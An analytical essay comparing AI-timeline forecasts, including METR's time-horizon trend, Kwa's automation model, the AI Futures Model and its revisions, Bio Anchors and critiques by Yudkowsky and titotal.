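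*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow. It estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributed the increase to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Developers had been rapidly increasing the computation they used for this method, and they couldn't keep doing so once it took up a large share of their total. The argument is reasonable, but the slowdown had not appeared in the reported trend by November 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

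The trend also provides little evidence about work that a computer can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. It reports that the length of real research tasks AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If Naam is right, a forecaster could predict the benchmark perfectly and still expect the automation of research years too early.

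### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa left out the time horizon and modelled the quantity of interest directly. In his model, f is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do. Three equations link it to the growth of computation and software:

research output: R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

software progress: dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

automated share: f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

L is the number of human researchers and C is the amount of computation. S is the efficiency of the algorithms, so C × S is effective compute.

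The first equation assumes that people work only on tasks that AI can't do. When AI does half the tasks, the same staff can concentrate on the other half, as if there were twice as many of them. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, human labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1−f), which is 2 when f is 0.5, 10 when f is 0.9 and 100 when f is 0.99. Research output rises by much less, because extra labour has diminishing returns, set by α, and experiments also need computation. With α at about 0.21, the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold speed-up in labour multiplies research output by only about 2.6.

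In the second equation, β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by S shows that software grows at a proportional rate of R/S^β. If β is 0.65, then after software improves tenfold, the same proportional improvement takes about 4.5 times as much research as before.

The third equation is an S-shaped curve that gives the share of tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute, approaching but never reaching 100%. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steep the curve is. Moving from 50% to 73% automation requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v), or about 17 if 1/v is 2.85.

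| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated, January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of research returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and computation, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further software progress, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
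| Computation | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then more slowly |

The model draws the uncertain inputs at random many times and records when f reaches 99%. The median date is 2032, which the METR note describing the model gives as "late 2032" in its introduction and "mid-2032" in its list of findings. Kwa, who spent about 15 hours on the work, says he doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

### The same answer on the back of an envelope

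Most of this result comes from a short calculation, which is not in Kwa's note. It takes the middle of his ranges, so f starts at 0.375 in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85. The ratio of automated to unautomated work has to rise from 0.6 to 99, a factor of 165. By the third equation, effective compute must then grow by 165 to the power of 2.85, which is about e^14.5, or two million. If computation grows 2.6x a year and software 5x, effective compute grows 13x a year:

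years to arrival = 14.5 / ln(13) ≈ 5.7

The short calculation gives late 2031, about a year before Kwa's median. It keeps software growth at 5x a year, while his model lets it change. In his model, more researchers, computation and automation raise research output, which alone would bring the date forward. With mid-range inputs, output rises about 2.4 times in the first year. But the software becomes harder to improve, and the same proportional gain takes about 2.7 times as much research, so software growth falls from 5x a year to a little over 4x. After 2029, staff and computation grow more slowly, which slows progress further. A rough year-by-year calculation using the model's equations gives a date around the end of 2032.

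The feedback between AI and research, which is the main reason to build such a model, changes the forecast by about a year. The inputs matter more. In the short calculation, raising 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 moves the forecast from the start of 2029 to mid-2034. In Kwa's own sensitivity analysis, β and 1/v had the largest effects and the other inputs mattered little. The date also depends on the level of automation being forecast. AI would reach 90% automation at the start of 2029 and 99.9% in early 2034, because each tenfold cut in the work left to people takes another two and a half years.

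Kwa's model leaves out several effects that could make AI research accelerate sooner. It has no separate measure of how well AI chooses experiments, no point at which AI can do everything, and no feedback from a growing economy to AI development. It also leaves out shortages of training data and deliberate slowdowns, which would delay automation.

Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That claim seems too strong for a model whose inputs are mostly educated guesses. He would like to test the model on pre-2026 data but expects this isn't feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

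### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model uses the same equation for software progress but describes research in much more detail. Its forecast has three stages:

| Stage | Starts from | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Today's AI | An "Automated Coder" that can replace a company's entire coding staff |
| Automating research taste | The Automated Coder | AI that makes all human researchers at the company obsolete |
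| Intelligence explosion | Fully automated research | Superintelligence, far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks |

The model uses METR's horizon trend to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. It first measures the trend in effective compute instead of calendar time, so each doubling of the horizon takes a certain increase in effective compute. It then extends the trend to the required horizon to find how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs. The estimated date can therefore change if companies run short of chips or if AI speeds up research, which a straight line on METR's chart doesn't allow for.

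Coding is only part of research. In the model, AI and human coders carry out experiments, but computation limits how many they can run. Having a hundred times as many coders work in parallel speeds up the coding only about tenfold. The value of each experiment depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing promising directions and learning from the results. The model assumes that the best researchers get 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher. As AI improves, it first replaces the people with the weakest research taste.

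This detail lets the model address whether progress speeds up once people are no longer needed, which a trend line can't do. Suppose computation stays fixed and only taste improves. If research output is proportional to S^m, where m measures how quickly taste improves with better software, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β). When m is larger than β, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last. With Lifland's inputs, taste alone would produce this acceleration in 38% of simulations, but in the median case each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before. The model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance within three years.

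*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives another reason for building a large model. Its designers were already weighing all these considerations in their heads, and writing them down lets other people see and change the guesses. That is an advantage, though a critic has 33 guesses to examine.

### One parameter, twenty-one years

The main uncertainty in the simple extrapolation remained in the more detailed model. Kwa reports that the model's date for the Automated Coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder than the last.

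A simplified example shows why this has such a large effect. Going from 320 minutes to 125 working years takes about 15.5 doublings. If each takes 5.5 months, the wait is about seven years. If the first takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait is less than four years. The horizon would then become infinite after 55 months (10 × 5.5), because the times for all the ever-shorter doublings add up to that total. In the full model, a longer wait also extends into years when computation grows more slowly, which delays the Automated Coder further.

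Kokotajlo prefers the accelerating curve because he reasons that if AI will eventually outperform people on coding tasks of any length, the horizon must become infinite at some point, which an ordinary exponential never does. METR favours the ordinary exponential because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity. Both arguments can be sound, since a trend can look exponential for years before it bends. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, switching to the ordinary exponential moved the date from 2029 to 2034, and a doubling time of four months brought it back to 2030.

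Forecasters who extend the trend by hand face the same choices. The 33-parameter model puts those choices into a longer calculation, but it adds no evidence about which are correct.

Kwa concludes from his own smaller model that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. This is good evidence that most of the extra parameters have little effect on the forecast, but only weak evidence that the forecast is right. Kwa took some of his inputs from other timelines models, and his path for computation after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model, so the two models could share errors. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

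### How the dates moved

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its accompanying timelines model predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. With median inputs, the model gave January 2027 if the horizon grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The blogger titotal criticised the model's equations. The December 2025 model gave December 2031, between three and five years later than those dates.

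The team broke down the five-year shift as follows:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | About 2 years later |
| Computation and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need computation as well as labour | About 1 year later |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly for the time horizon | About 1 year later |

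Only 0.6 of the five years came from measured horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. Most of the rest came from changes to the model. The old model's designers had unknowingly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever, even though improvements get harder to find. A programming error also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The added detail therefore corrected a real bias, but the episode also shows that a published model can be wrong by years for reasons that no new data would have revealed.

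AI Futures Project then reversed direction. In April 2026, it moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. They had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 because of new measurements. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, that cut alone makes the date about half a year earlier.

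By August the team was less confident in the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to estimate the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

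The uplift method also has a version with only three parameters, which assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central inputs were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and a required uplift of 20x. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. With a present uplift of 1.04x, which he treated as roughly a lower bound, the date is about two years later.

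Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is more impressive because he guessed the inputs before seeing the results. But the three methods were not independent, since they all used the same model of how effective compute grows and he chose all the inputs himself.

### The November 2026 revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now think that AI able to replace all human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

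The main reason was a METR study of Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

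The largest correction in the December model moved the date about two years later by assuming that AI helps less before it fully automates coding. METR's estimate suggests that this help is already large. If METR is right, the correction may have gone too far.

The evidence has serious gaps, however. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the data that METR considered most useful. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

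Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the revision is in the right direction but too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that when growth is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates can move the date a lot.

Over 19 months, the team's forecasts moved several years later, then most of the way back. The next revision will probably move any of these dates by a year or more.

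### Grading *AI 2027*

A detailed scenario has a clear advantage over a bare date because it makes many predictions that people can check early. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened in its first eight months. For each quantitative prediction, the team estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast.

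Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, but the results varied a lot:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI company (OpenAI), 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

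SWE-bench scores rose from 72% by only about a fifth of the predicted gain. The speed-up of AI research was also well behind the forecast, mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the starting level. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* simulation, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally published, which contained an error.

The overall score depends on how the results are averaged. Averaging categories of prediction gives 65%, while taking the median of the individual predictions gives 84%. The team sensibly used the first method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computation, and it didn't want that subject to dominate, but the choice changes the dates. In the scenario, the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at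 84%, from about May 2027 to mid-2028. The team then allowed for slower growth in computation and staff, which moved its own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The team graded its own work, and for research speed-up it compared one of its estimates with another. The exercise is still useful because the predictions were specific and the team published the misses. But it tests only the opening of the scenario. *AI 2027* could be right about 2025 and still be wrong about its unusual claims, which concern what happens after AI automates coding.

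### What forecasters expected of 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a larger set of short-term forecasts. In early 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had some experience in AI, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
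| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

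The forecasts of test scores were good, except for Cybench. On FrontierMath, one new result made the forecasts more accurate. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and then OpenAI's o3 model raised it to about 24%. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the final score, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse. Respondents could give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of these ranges for RE-Bench, but only 58% for revenue.

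The revenue forecast was a simple extrapolation that failed within a year. The survey gave a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying that multiple to the true figure gives about $22 billion, so the bad starting point explains roughly half of the error on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth, as many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold.

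People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly lower on the research-related tests than people who expected them later, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland disagrees in this way with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.

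## Does the calculation produce the date, or does the forecaster's judgement?

At least three people have put their own inputs into the Bio Anchors spreadsheet. Cotra's median was 2052, Scott Alexander got about 2065, and Daniel Kokotajlo recalls getting about 2030. They used the same model, so the 35-year spread comes from their judgement about the inputs. A critic asked Kokotajlo why he didn't admit that the intuition comes first and the parameters afterwards. He replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepts that people often fit models to what they already believe.

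### Yudkowsky's case against biological comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in his 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that facts about brains can't tell anyone when AGI will arrive. The date depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation AGI takes at each level of knowledge. In the terms of the arrival formula, the requirement is a function R(K) of the state of knowledge K, and AGI becomes feasible in the year t when:

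C(t) = R(K(t))

Forecasters can graph C, but nobody has a good measure of K or knows the function R. Yudkowsky uses a joke law to illustrate the problem: the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Someone certain of this law would know the danger was growing, but couldn't date the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

Yudkowsky thinks the brain doesn't supply a single value of R, because brains and machines use computation so differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks comparing operations per second is no better justified. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do as a rapid sequence of steps. Engineers could build intelligence with less computation than a brain uses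 if they understood it well, but might need far more if they didn't.

Methods also change in ways that forecasters can't foresee. In 1988 researchers wrote chess programs and ran them, and hardly anyone expected that training a system would take millions of times as much computation as running it. As late as 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a machine-learning contest, averaged 107 models because there was no standard way to get better results by putting much more computation into a single model. Yudkowsky expected another change of this kind if AGI took until 2050, and he thought it would make Cotra's parameters irrelevant.

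Holden Karnofsky answered the 20-watt comparison in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI steadily improved as it used more power, if it gained insect-like abilities while using roughly as much power as an insect, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. His answer is good because the case for computation rests partly on evidence from machines.

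Karnofsky's main defence is that Bio Anchors sets a rough upper bound on the wait. Cotra estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, and a cheaper route would bring it sooner. She expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very near term, when a shortage of data or testing might delay it, and to understate the chance by 2075, when researchers would probably have found a different route. But Karnofsky also quotes her saying that it was most reasonable to read the output as a rough central estimate, so readers who took 2052 as her best guess were not misreading her.

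The bound also fails if the expensive route doesn't work. Yudkowsky guessed that a network with GPT-3's exact design, enlarged to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design would probably be enough, given decades of further work. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky's view. But developers also added reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before they answer, so nobody has cleanly tested Yudkowsky's guess.

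Yudkowsky also proposed a test against the past. If better algorithms halve the necessary computation every two to three years, then 2006 methods should be able to match any 2021 AI system by using about fifty times as much computation. He found this absurd, because researchers in 2006 could barely train networks with more than a few layers. This was a good test that anyone could have run in 2020, but it is mostly evidence against Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress. At the 3x a year that Epoch AI later measured, the factor over 15 years is 14 million instead of fifty, which is much easier to believe.

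His historical argument is weaker. He treats Moravec's *Mind Children* as an early failure of the method, saying it predicted strong AI in 2010. But Moravec's own date for humanlike AI was about 2028, so that forecast has not failed yet. Karnofsky took Moravec's date to be 2010 to 2020 and was still impressed, because in 1988 most people thought such machines were nowhere close.

In 2026 Alexander judged that the new method Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he still credits Yudkowsky with a different argument, that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would look hard for something better and find it before the 2050s. In both cases AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought, and Alexander thinks the first is now happening.

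That argument supports an earlier date without showing that the calculation was worthless. Yudkowsky separates the two claims. In his dialogue, an imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that an estimate can't be both uninformative and predictably too late, and he concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He then says that the biological estimate provides very little information, and that he thinks Cotra's dates are too late because of a separate model of his own. If AGI arrives in 2032, he will have been right that the dates were too late, but his claim that the estimate was uninformative will look doubtful, because Cotra's method gives about the same date once the growth rates are corrected.

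Yudkowsky's objection therefore holds against anyone who uses the human brain as a basis for predicting a particular year, because R depends on what researchers will discover. It does not rule out a loose upper bound, as long as the expensive route would work.

### Which assumption matters?

According to Alexander, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, argued that Bio Anchors, despite its apparent complexity, rested on little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, the argument goes, somebody will eventually be able to afford AGI, even by a method as absurd as simulating all of animal evolution. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the results also depended on a forecast of algorithmic progress, which might deserve even less trust.

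Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth, and that Bio Anchors was useful once readers granted its assumptions. He thinks nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. But he thinks nostalgebraist's aside about algorithms turned out to matter more than the main complaint about Moore's law.

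The simplified calculation used earlier for the post-mortem, with a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, shows why. The table gives the wait in years when one source of growth stops and the others continue:

| What stops improving | With Cotra's growth rates | With Epoch AI's growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 12 |
| Computation per dollar | 46 | 14 |
| Algorithms | 46 | 22 |

With Cotra's rates, cheaper hardware and better algorithms were equally important, because she expected both to improve by about 1.3x a year. Her limit on spending, which this calculation leaves out, would have made a halt in hardware progress delay the date even more. Given the numbers then available, Nostalgebraist had good reason to single out Moore's law. With the measured rates, a halt in hardware progress delays the date by two years, compared with ten for a halt in algorithmic progress.

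The general objection still holds, even though its main example did not. It applies more to elaborate models than to calculation itself, because a three-number formula depends just as heavily on its inputs, but those inputs are hard to overlook.

### Did the answer come first?

Yudkowsky makes a more personal charge in his dialogue, saying he had wondered which "tunable underdetermined parameters" led Cotra's model to produce an estimate of thirty years. Cotra's report appeared in 2020 with a median of about 2050. Charles Platt had observed that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away, a pattern now called Platt's law. Thirty years is soon enough to be interesting but far enough away to sound sensible.

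Karnofsky thinks the match is looser than it looks. His own median estimate was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within 15. He also thought the trend in a chart of past forecasts would put the date more than 30 years away for a forecast made in 2020. A commenter who fitted the line agreed, but found that the median wait was 25 years when forecasts for dates after 2100 were excluded. Forecasters do seem to have this habit, but they follow it only roughly.

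If a date comes from a calculation and progress matches the inputs, the date stays the same and the wait gets shorter. A forecaster who chooses thirty years because it sounds right will instead push the date a year later every year. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040, so her wait had fallen from thirty years to 18. That is poor support for Platt's law, although opinion around her was moving in the same direction.

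Yudkowsky reopened the dispute in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which invited readers to refute his view. He believed that Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most useful ways to do good, had reached bad timelines by invalid reasoning, and that these views had controlled funding and displaced saner ones. The argument continued into 2026, when Alexander published his post-mortem.

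Yudkowsky blames the funder more than Cotra. In his account, an organisation can sincerely commission a long report and choose a sincere researcher whose conclusion won't shock it. The charge is more plausible because it doesn't require anyone to lie, but this makes it harder to test, since evidence of Cotra's honesty doesn't count against it.

Karnofsky's earlier reply contains a partial defence. Open Philanthropy released the report as a draft for comment, in a set of online documents, and he says it never pushed readers to treat it as a polished publication. Yudkowsky thinks long caveats and alternative calculations make readers trust a report more, even though the uncertainty should have led its author to start again.

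Karnofsky also says that he and, to a lesser extent, Cotra tend to choose later dates than the report alone would suggest, because they think a claim as large as theirs carries a burden of proof. This judgement may be sensible, but it has nothing to do with computation. Because he states it openly, readers can remove its effect from the dates.

Other evidence about motives is thin. In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one person recalls a confidential 2018 talk given by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss the danger. If this memory is accurate, some private timelines were shorter than the public ones, and people kept them secret for strategic reasons rather than to please a funder.

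A commenter on Astral Codex Ten calls the theory of social pressure "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". The same commenter used to suspect the opposite bias, that people forecast early dates because they hope to live to see AGI. If motives can explain an early date as easily as a late one, the date alone is not evidence of either bias. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023, most of whom had no tie to Open Philanthropy, also gave a late median, 2047, so a late date evidently didn't require pressure from that funder.

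The forecaster's individual choices are better evidence than the final date. Honest errors should push the date earlier about as often as later, unless they have a common cause, while a biased forecaster's choices should mostly push it towards the comfortable answer. Three of Cotra's departures from her starting evidence are easy to classify:

| Choice | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve more slowly than in the image-recognition study | Later |
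| AI designs need ten times as much computation as a brain | Later |
| The price of computation falls faster than it had recently | Earlier |

Suppose a biased forecaster pushes the date later in 80% of such choices and an honest one in 50%. Both are then about equally likely to push it later in two out of three, so these choices are almost no evidence about bias. Sixteen out of twenty independent choices would be 47 times as likely from the biased forecaster. To test for bias, an analyst would therefore need a full record of the choices, including the ones Cotra considered and rejected.

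Dated drafts would be even more useful, because they could show whether she changed inputs after seeing the result and whether she stopped once the date looked reasonable. Without such records, the dispute establishes only that she could have used the model's freedom to reach a comfortable date. The study she relied on is an adequate innocent explanation for her mistake on algorithms.

### titotal and the AI 2027 curve

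Computer code records a forecaster's choices better than prose does. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), the computational physicist titotal went through the code for the *AI 2027* timelines model. titotal complains that the model has little empirical validation and that its authors chose its most important curve without good evidence.

The modellers gave about 40% of the probability to an accelerating time horizon, with each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after time t is:

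H = H₀ × 2ⁿ, where n = log(1 − αt/T₀) / log(1 − α)

H₀ is the starting horizon and n is the number of doublings so far. With the modellers' central values, T₀ is 4.5 months and α is 0.1, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon, which the modellers set at 15 minutes, has no effect on that date. A curve that started from 15 nanoseconds would take 44 months to reach 15 minutes and would become infinite a month later. When a Reddit user started the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

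An odd curve can be a good approximation over a short period, so titotal looked at the reasons for choosing it. One was that the step from week-long tasks to year-long ones might be about half as hard as the step from hour-long tasks to week-long ones. titotal doubts this for language models, which have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Another was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if companies used to hold models longer before release, more time separates the old and new models than their release dates suggest, and progress has been slower than those dates imply. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, agreed to remove that argument.

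The model also failed a check against the past. When run backwards, it implied that AI research was more than 50% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the modellers had estimated that AI tools had sped up progress by only 3% to 30%.

titotal's most revealing discovery concerns RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skill. The modellers fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores to estimate when AI would match the best human. They had to assume the curve's upper limit, and they set it well above that human score. The fit gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. But the simulation never used the fit. Each forecaster entered a range directly, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland told titotal that the fit had informed these estimates. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word because a table did list the ranges, but still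 thought readers would assume that the fitted curve fed the simulation. For this input, at least, judgement produced the date and the calculation was an illustration.

titotal then drew six curves, each with some argument for why it fits the data, and worked out when each would reach a horizon of ten years at 80% reliability. That was Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder at the time.

| Curve | Reaches ten years |
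|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* curve, with AI speeding up research | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at about ten hours | Never |

titotal endorses none of them. By November 2026 the first had clearly failed, since the best systems were still at about a working week, and the reported doubling time was close to the assumption behind the third. New data can eliminate some curves, but in 2025 the choice among them was largely a matter of judgement.

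Lifland accepted several corrections, and his revised model treated the 10% figure as uncertain. On the wider complaint, he replied that some important factors have no good data, so forecasters have to judge them. That is a fair defence of including those factors. Leaving out AI's effect on research because nobody has measured it well means assuming that the effect is zero, which is also a judgement and probably a worse one. METR's simple exponential also depends on a judgement that the recent speed-up will not last.

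The reply doesn't justify the RE-Bench step, where data existed but the forecasters entered different dates, or the use of a single value for α in the original model. If nobody can measure a quantity that decides the date, the forecast should show how much the date changes as that quantity varies. titotal's objection refutes the claim that data supported the curve, but it doesn't show that an early date was wrong.

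### One group of forecasters, two dates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was close to an experiment comparing judgement with calculation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked subject specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, to forecast directly when AGI would arrive. They also forecast some of the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors model, including the price of computing and spending on large training runs. When analysts put these forecasts into the model, it gave a different date from the one the forecasters had stated.

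The mismatch shows that the forecasters' stated date did not come from that calculation, but not which date was better. The forecasters may have rejected Cotra's view that enough computation would produce transformative AI, or they may never have worked out what their inputs implied. The tournament had no question about how much computation AGI would need, so the analysts had to use Cotra's estimate, and part of the difference may reflect her judgement rather than the forecasters'. The question that asked directly for a date also used a different definition from hers.

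The forecasts closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so both dates are now only of historical interest. The design is still worth repeating, because asking for the inputs and the date separately reveals any disagreement between them, which a forecaster could otherwise remove by adjusting the inputs to match the date.

### Separating calculation from rationalisation

Forecasters can make such adjustments harder by writing down each input value, its source and the reason for any departure from that source before they run the model and publish the result. They can still correct mistakes afterwards, but they record each change and how far it moved the date. This works imperfectly with the arrival formula, which is so simple that anyone who knows it can roughly work out the answer while choosing the inputs. Two people can reduce this problem by estimating the requirement and the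 growth rate separately, without seeing each other's number.

Independent replication can also show how much the date depends on judgement. A second team gets the question, the definition and the evidence, but not the first team's date or inputs. If the two dates are far apart, the evidence leaves much of the answer to judgement. Close dates are reassuring only to the extent that the teams don't share opinions and sources. A team that rebuilds a model from its written description can also find places where the code differs from that description. titotal could find the unused RE-Bench fit because the *AI 2027* team had published its code.

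The forecaster should also publish the range of dates that defensible choices allow. For Bio Anchors, the simplified calculation suggests what that range would have been in 2020. The gap was roughly nine orders of magnitude under Cotra's short horizon and fifteen under her long one. The evidence she cited was consistent with algorithms improving by 1.3x to 1.9x a year and the price of computation halving every two and a half to four years. If spending grows at her long-run rate of 1.4x a year, the most favourable combination gives a wait of 17 years and the least favourable gives 45, which means a range of 2037 to 2065.

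Readers could have seen from that range that the 2052 date depended heavily on Cotra's choices, but the range would still have excluded 2032, the date that follows from Epoch AI's growth rates.

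## How much weight should a simple estimate get?

A model's output doesn't allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Cotra's report gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, but that figure depended on the growth rates she assumed and on her view of what such a system would need. A reader who doubts either assumption needs a way to turn that doubt into a probability.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

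A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. The full probability of an event X has two parts:

P(X) = P(X if sound) × P(sound) + P(X if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of AGI by some date, and a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the model's argument is sound. If the argument is unsound, the forecaster would put the chance of AGI by that date at 15%. The forecaster's combined estimate is then 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 15%, or 37.5%. The fallback estimate of 15% matters as much as the model's estimate here, because changing either by ten percentage points changes the combined estimate by five.

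| Chance that the model is sound | Fallback 5% | Fallback 15% | Fallback 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 24% | 44% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 49% | 51% | 56% |

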